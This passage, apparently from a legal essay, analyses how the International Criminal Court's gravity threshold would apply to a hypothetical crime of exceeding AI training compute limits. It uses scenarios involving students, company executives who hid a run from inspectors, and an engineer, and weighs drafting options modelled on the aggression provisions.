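The students committed the crime, because they knew they had passed the limit and continued. But the excess was small, they hid nothing, and they deleted the model, so judges would probably find the case marginal, and the Prosecutor would be very unlikely to bring it. It is less clear how much their report would help them. The pre-trial judges in Al Hassan's case took guidance from parts of the sentencing rules that do not mention conduct after the crime, which appears in a separate list of mitigating factors. However, the Appeals Chamber allows judges to consider all relevant factors, so the defence could rely on the report.

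If the students had put the model online before reporting the breach, they could no longer have undone what they did, and their case would be much closer to the threshold.

In the company's case, the accused would be the executives who ordered the run, since the Court cannot try a company. The scale and manner of their conduct point towards gravity, because they exceeded the limit tenfold, planned the breach and deceived the people responsible for preventing it. The defence would argue that nobody has been hurt and that the system may be harmless. On the Appeals Chamber's reasoning, the case should still be admissible, because states would have chosen to include the crime in the Statute and nothing about this breach makes it unusually minor.

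For an engineer, the first issue is guilt. An engineer who did not know the size of the training run would lack the knowledge that the crime requires. One who did know would be guilty only if the contribution also met the conditions in Article 25 for assisting a crime.

If those conditions are met, the engineer's junior position does not settle the question of gravity. The case would include the company's whole run, so the engineer could not ask the judges to consider only a few hundred lines of code. What the code did would matter more. A data-loading routine that the company also used in lawful projects would be a minor contribution, but code that divided the run among several sites so that no inspector could see the total would be central to the crime.

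The Prosecutor might still prefer to use the engineer as a witness. In the 2006 appeal, the Prosecutor argued that investigating lower-ranking suspects can be necessary to build a case against their leaders. A case against the engineer could therefore be admissible but never brought, or brought mainly because the executives were harder to arrest.

### Judging impact when nobody has been harmed

None of the three cases has a known victim, whereas people had died or suffered serious abuse in every decision described above. The Court's procedural rules define victims as people and certain institutions that have already suffered harm, so nobody could take part in a trial as a victim or claim reparations.

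The Statute punishes some conduct before any harm results. A person who directly and publicly incites others to commit genocide is guilty even if nobody follows the call. A commander who directs an attack at civilians can be guilty even if every shell misses. Judges could therefore find that a crime based on risk belongs in the Statute, but they have little guidance on distinguishing a serious risk from a minor one.

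Judging the impact of AI development by its expected death toll, meaning the number of people who might die multiplied by the probability, produces absurd results. If judges accepted that a training run had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected toll would be 8,000, and even the students' run could look graver than the attack at Haskanita. Nobody can measure the probability either, so the result would depend almost entirely on which expert the judges believed.

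Public fear would not be a good substitute, because people might panic about a harmless model or ignore a dangerous one. A prosecutor who cited polls or protests against a company's system would also be relying on something very close to the social alarm that the Appeals Chamber rejected in 2006.

Abu Garda's case suggests a better approach. The attack on Haskanita was grave partly because it damaged a mission that protected other people. A company that deceives inspectors similarly damages a system meant to protect everyone, and a prosecutor can prove this harm without predicting what the model will do. The comparison is imperfect because the attackers also killed twelve people. An inspection system is also less valuable if the limit it enforces is a poor guide to danger.

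Judges could also consider facts that made the risk larger or harder to reverse:

- whether the developer copied the model, released it or let it operate without supervision
- whether tests had shown dangerous abilities, and what the developer did about them
- whether the developer stopped when told to
- whether anyone could still delete the system

Judges could use these facts to distinguish the students from the company without calculating the probability of disaster. The facts would not help with a developer who acted openly and carefully but built something extremely dangerous. In that case, the judges would have to rely on evidence about the system itself.

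### Whether gravity can rescue a broad definition

A drafter might argue that the definition can safely be broad because Article 17(1)(d) will exclude trivial cases. The drafting history gives this some support. According to the ICC, the gravity clause dates from when the Court's proposed jurisdiction included crimes under other treaties, such as drug offences and terrorism. Some of those treaties covered common and very broad offences, and the International Law Commission feared that minor cases would overwhelm the Court. A crime of exceeding a technical limit in an AI treaty would resemble these offences more than it resembles genocide, so judges might apply the clause more actively than they do now.

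The reasoning in Al Hassan's case suggests that judges might be reluctant to exclude minor breaches of an AI limit. The Appeals Chamber treats gravity as a narrow exception because states carefully selected crimes that are very serious by nature. If most breaches of an AI limit were minor, excluding them would apply that exception to the typical case, contrary to the purpose the judges described. Judges might also reason that states must have considered even small breaches serious, since they added the offence to a Statute reserved for "the most serious crimes".

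Critics can also say that a prosecutor's choice of cases does not tell people in advance what is criminal. Under the principle of legality, the definition of the crime should do that. A developer could read the Prosecutor's policies, but they do not bind later Prosecutors, and opinions on gravity can change or conflict. Völkerrechtsblog's *(In)Sufficient Gravity of Cases before the International Criminal Court* discusses the abuse and killing of Iraqi civilians by British soldiers, which the Prosecutor declined to investigate in 2006 because the evidence then showed fewer than 20 victims. His successor reopened the examination in 2014 after receiving many more allegations. The flotilla dispute is an even clearer example of the problem, because the Prosecutor and two judges disagreed about gravity on largely the same facts.

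This objection is strongest when the definition is vague. If the crime were "developing AI that may endanger humanity", developers would have to guess which projects a Prosecutor might consider grave. With a clear numerical limit, the students knew they were breaking the law, so they could not fairly complain about a lack of notice. They could still complain that the law had put a small breach in the same category as mass murder.

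Article 17(1)(d) would not remove that label or protect the students from prosecution in national courts. Many member states copy the Statute's crimes into national law, often without a similar gravity rule. The Court could decide that the students' case was too minor, and they could still be tried at home for the same international crime. They might also have trouble travelling, finding work or obtaining chips while prosecutors decided.

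### Writing a gravity requirement into the crime

States could avoid much of this by making gravity part of the offence, as they did with aggression. The simplest way would be to copy Article 8 bis and cover only training runs that, by their character, gravity and scale, were a "manifest violation" of the AI treaty. The students would then probably not be guilty of the international crime, or of an offence under national laws that copied its definition.

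"Manifest" would be harder to apply to AI, however. Judges can compare an invasion with many past wars and border incidents, but they would have no such record of unlawful training runs. The Court has not yet interpreted the word in a case of aggression, so judges would have no settled meaning to apply to an AI crime.

More specific conditions would give better notice of what is criminal. In a hypothetical version, a person would commit the crime only if the training run was at least five times the limit, or if the person knowingly hid an unauthorised run from inspectors. The prosecutor would have to prove that the accused knew the facts that met the condition. The students would be innocent because they would meet neither condition. The company's executives would meet both, and the engineer's guilt would depend on what the engineer knew and contributed.

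States could also copy the leadership requirement in Article 8 bis, which limits aggression to people who can effectively control or direct a state's political or military action. An AI version could cover only those who effectively control a training project. Employees would then know that ordinary technical work could not lead to an international trial. But a senior engineer who designed the whole method of concealment without running the project could not be prosecuted either.

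Specific conditions would create a new limit for developers to stay under. A company could openly train a dangerous system with 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, in breach of the AI treaty, without committing the international crime. States would therefore need national offences for breaches below the fivefold margin. The international crime might also need a third condition to cover developers who continue after the treaty's authority has ordered them to stop.
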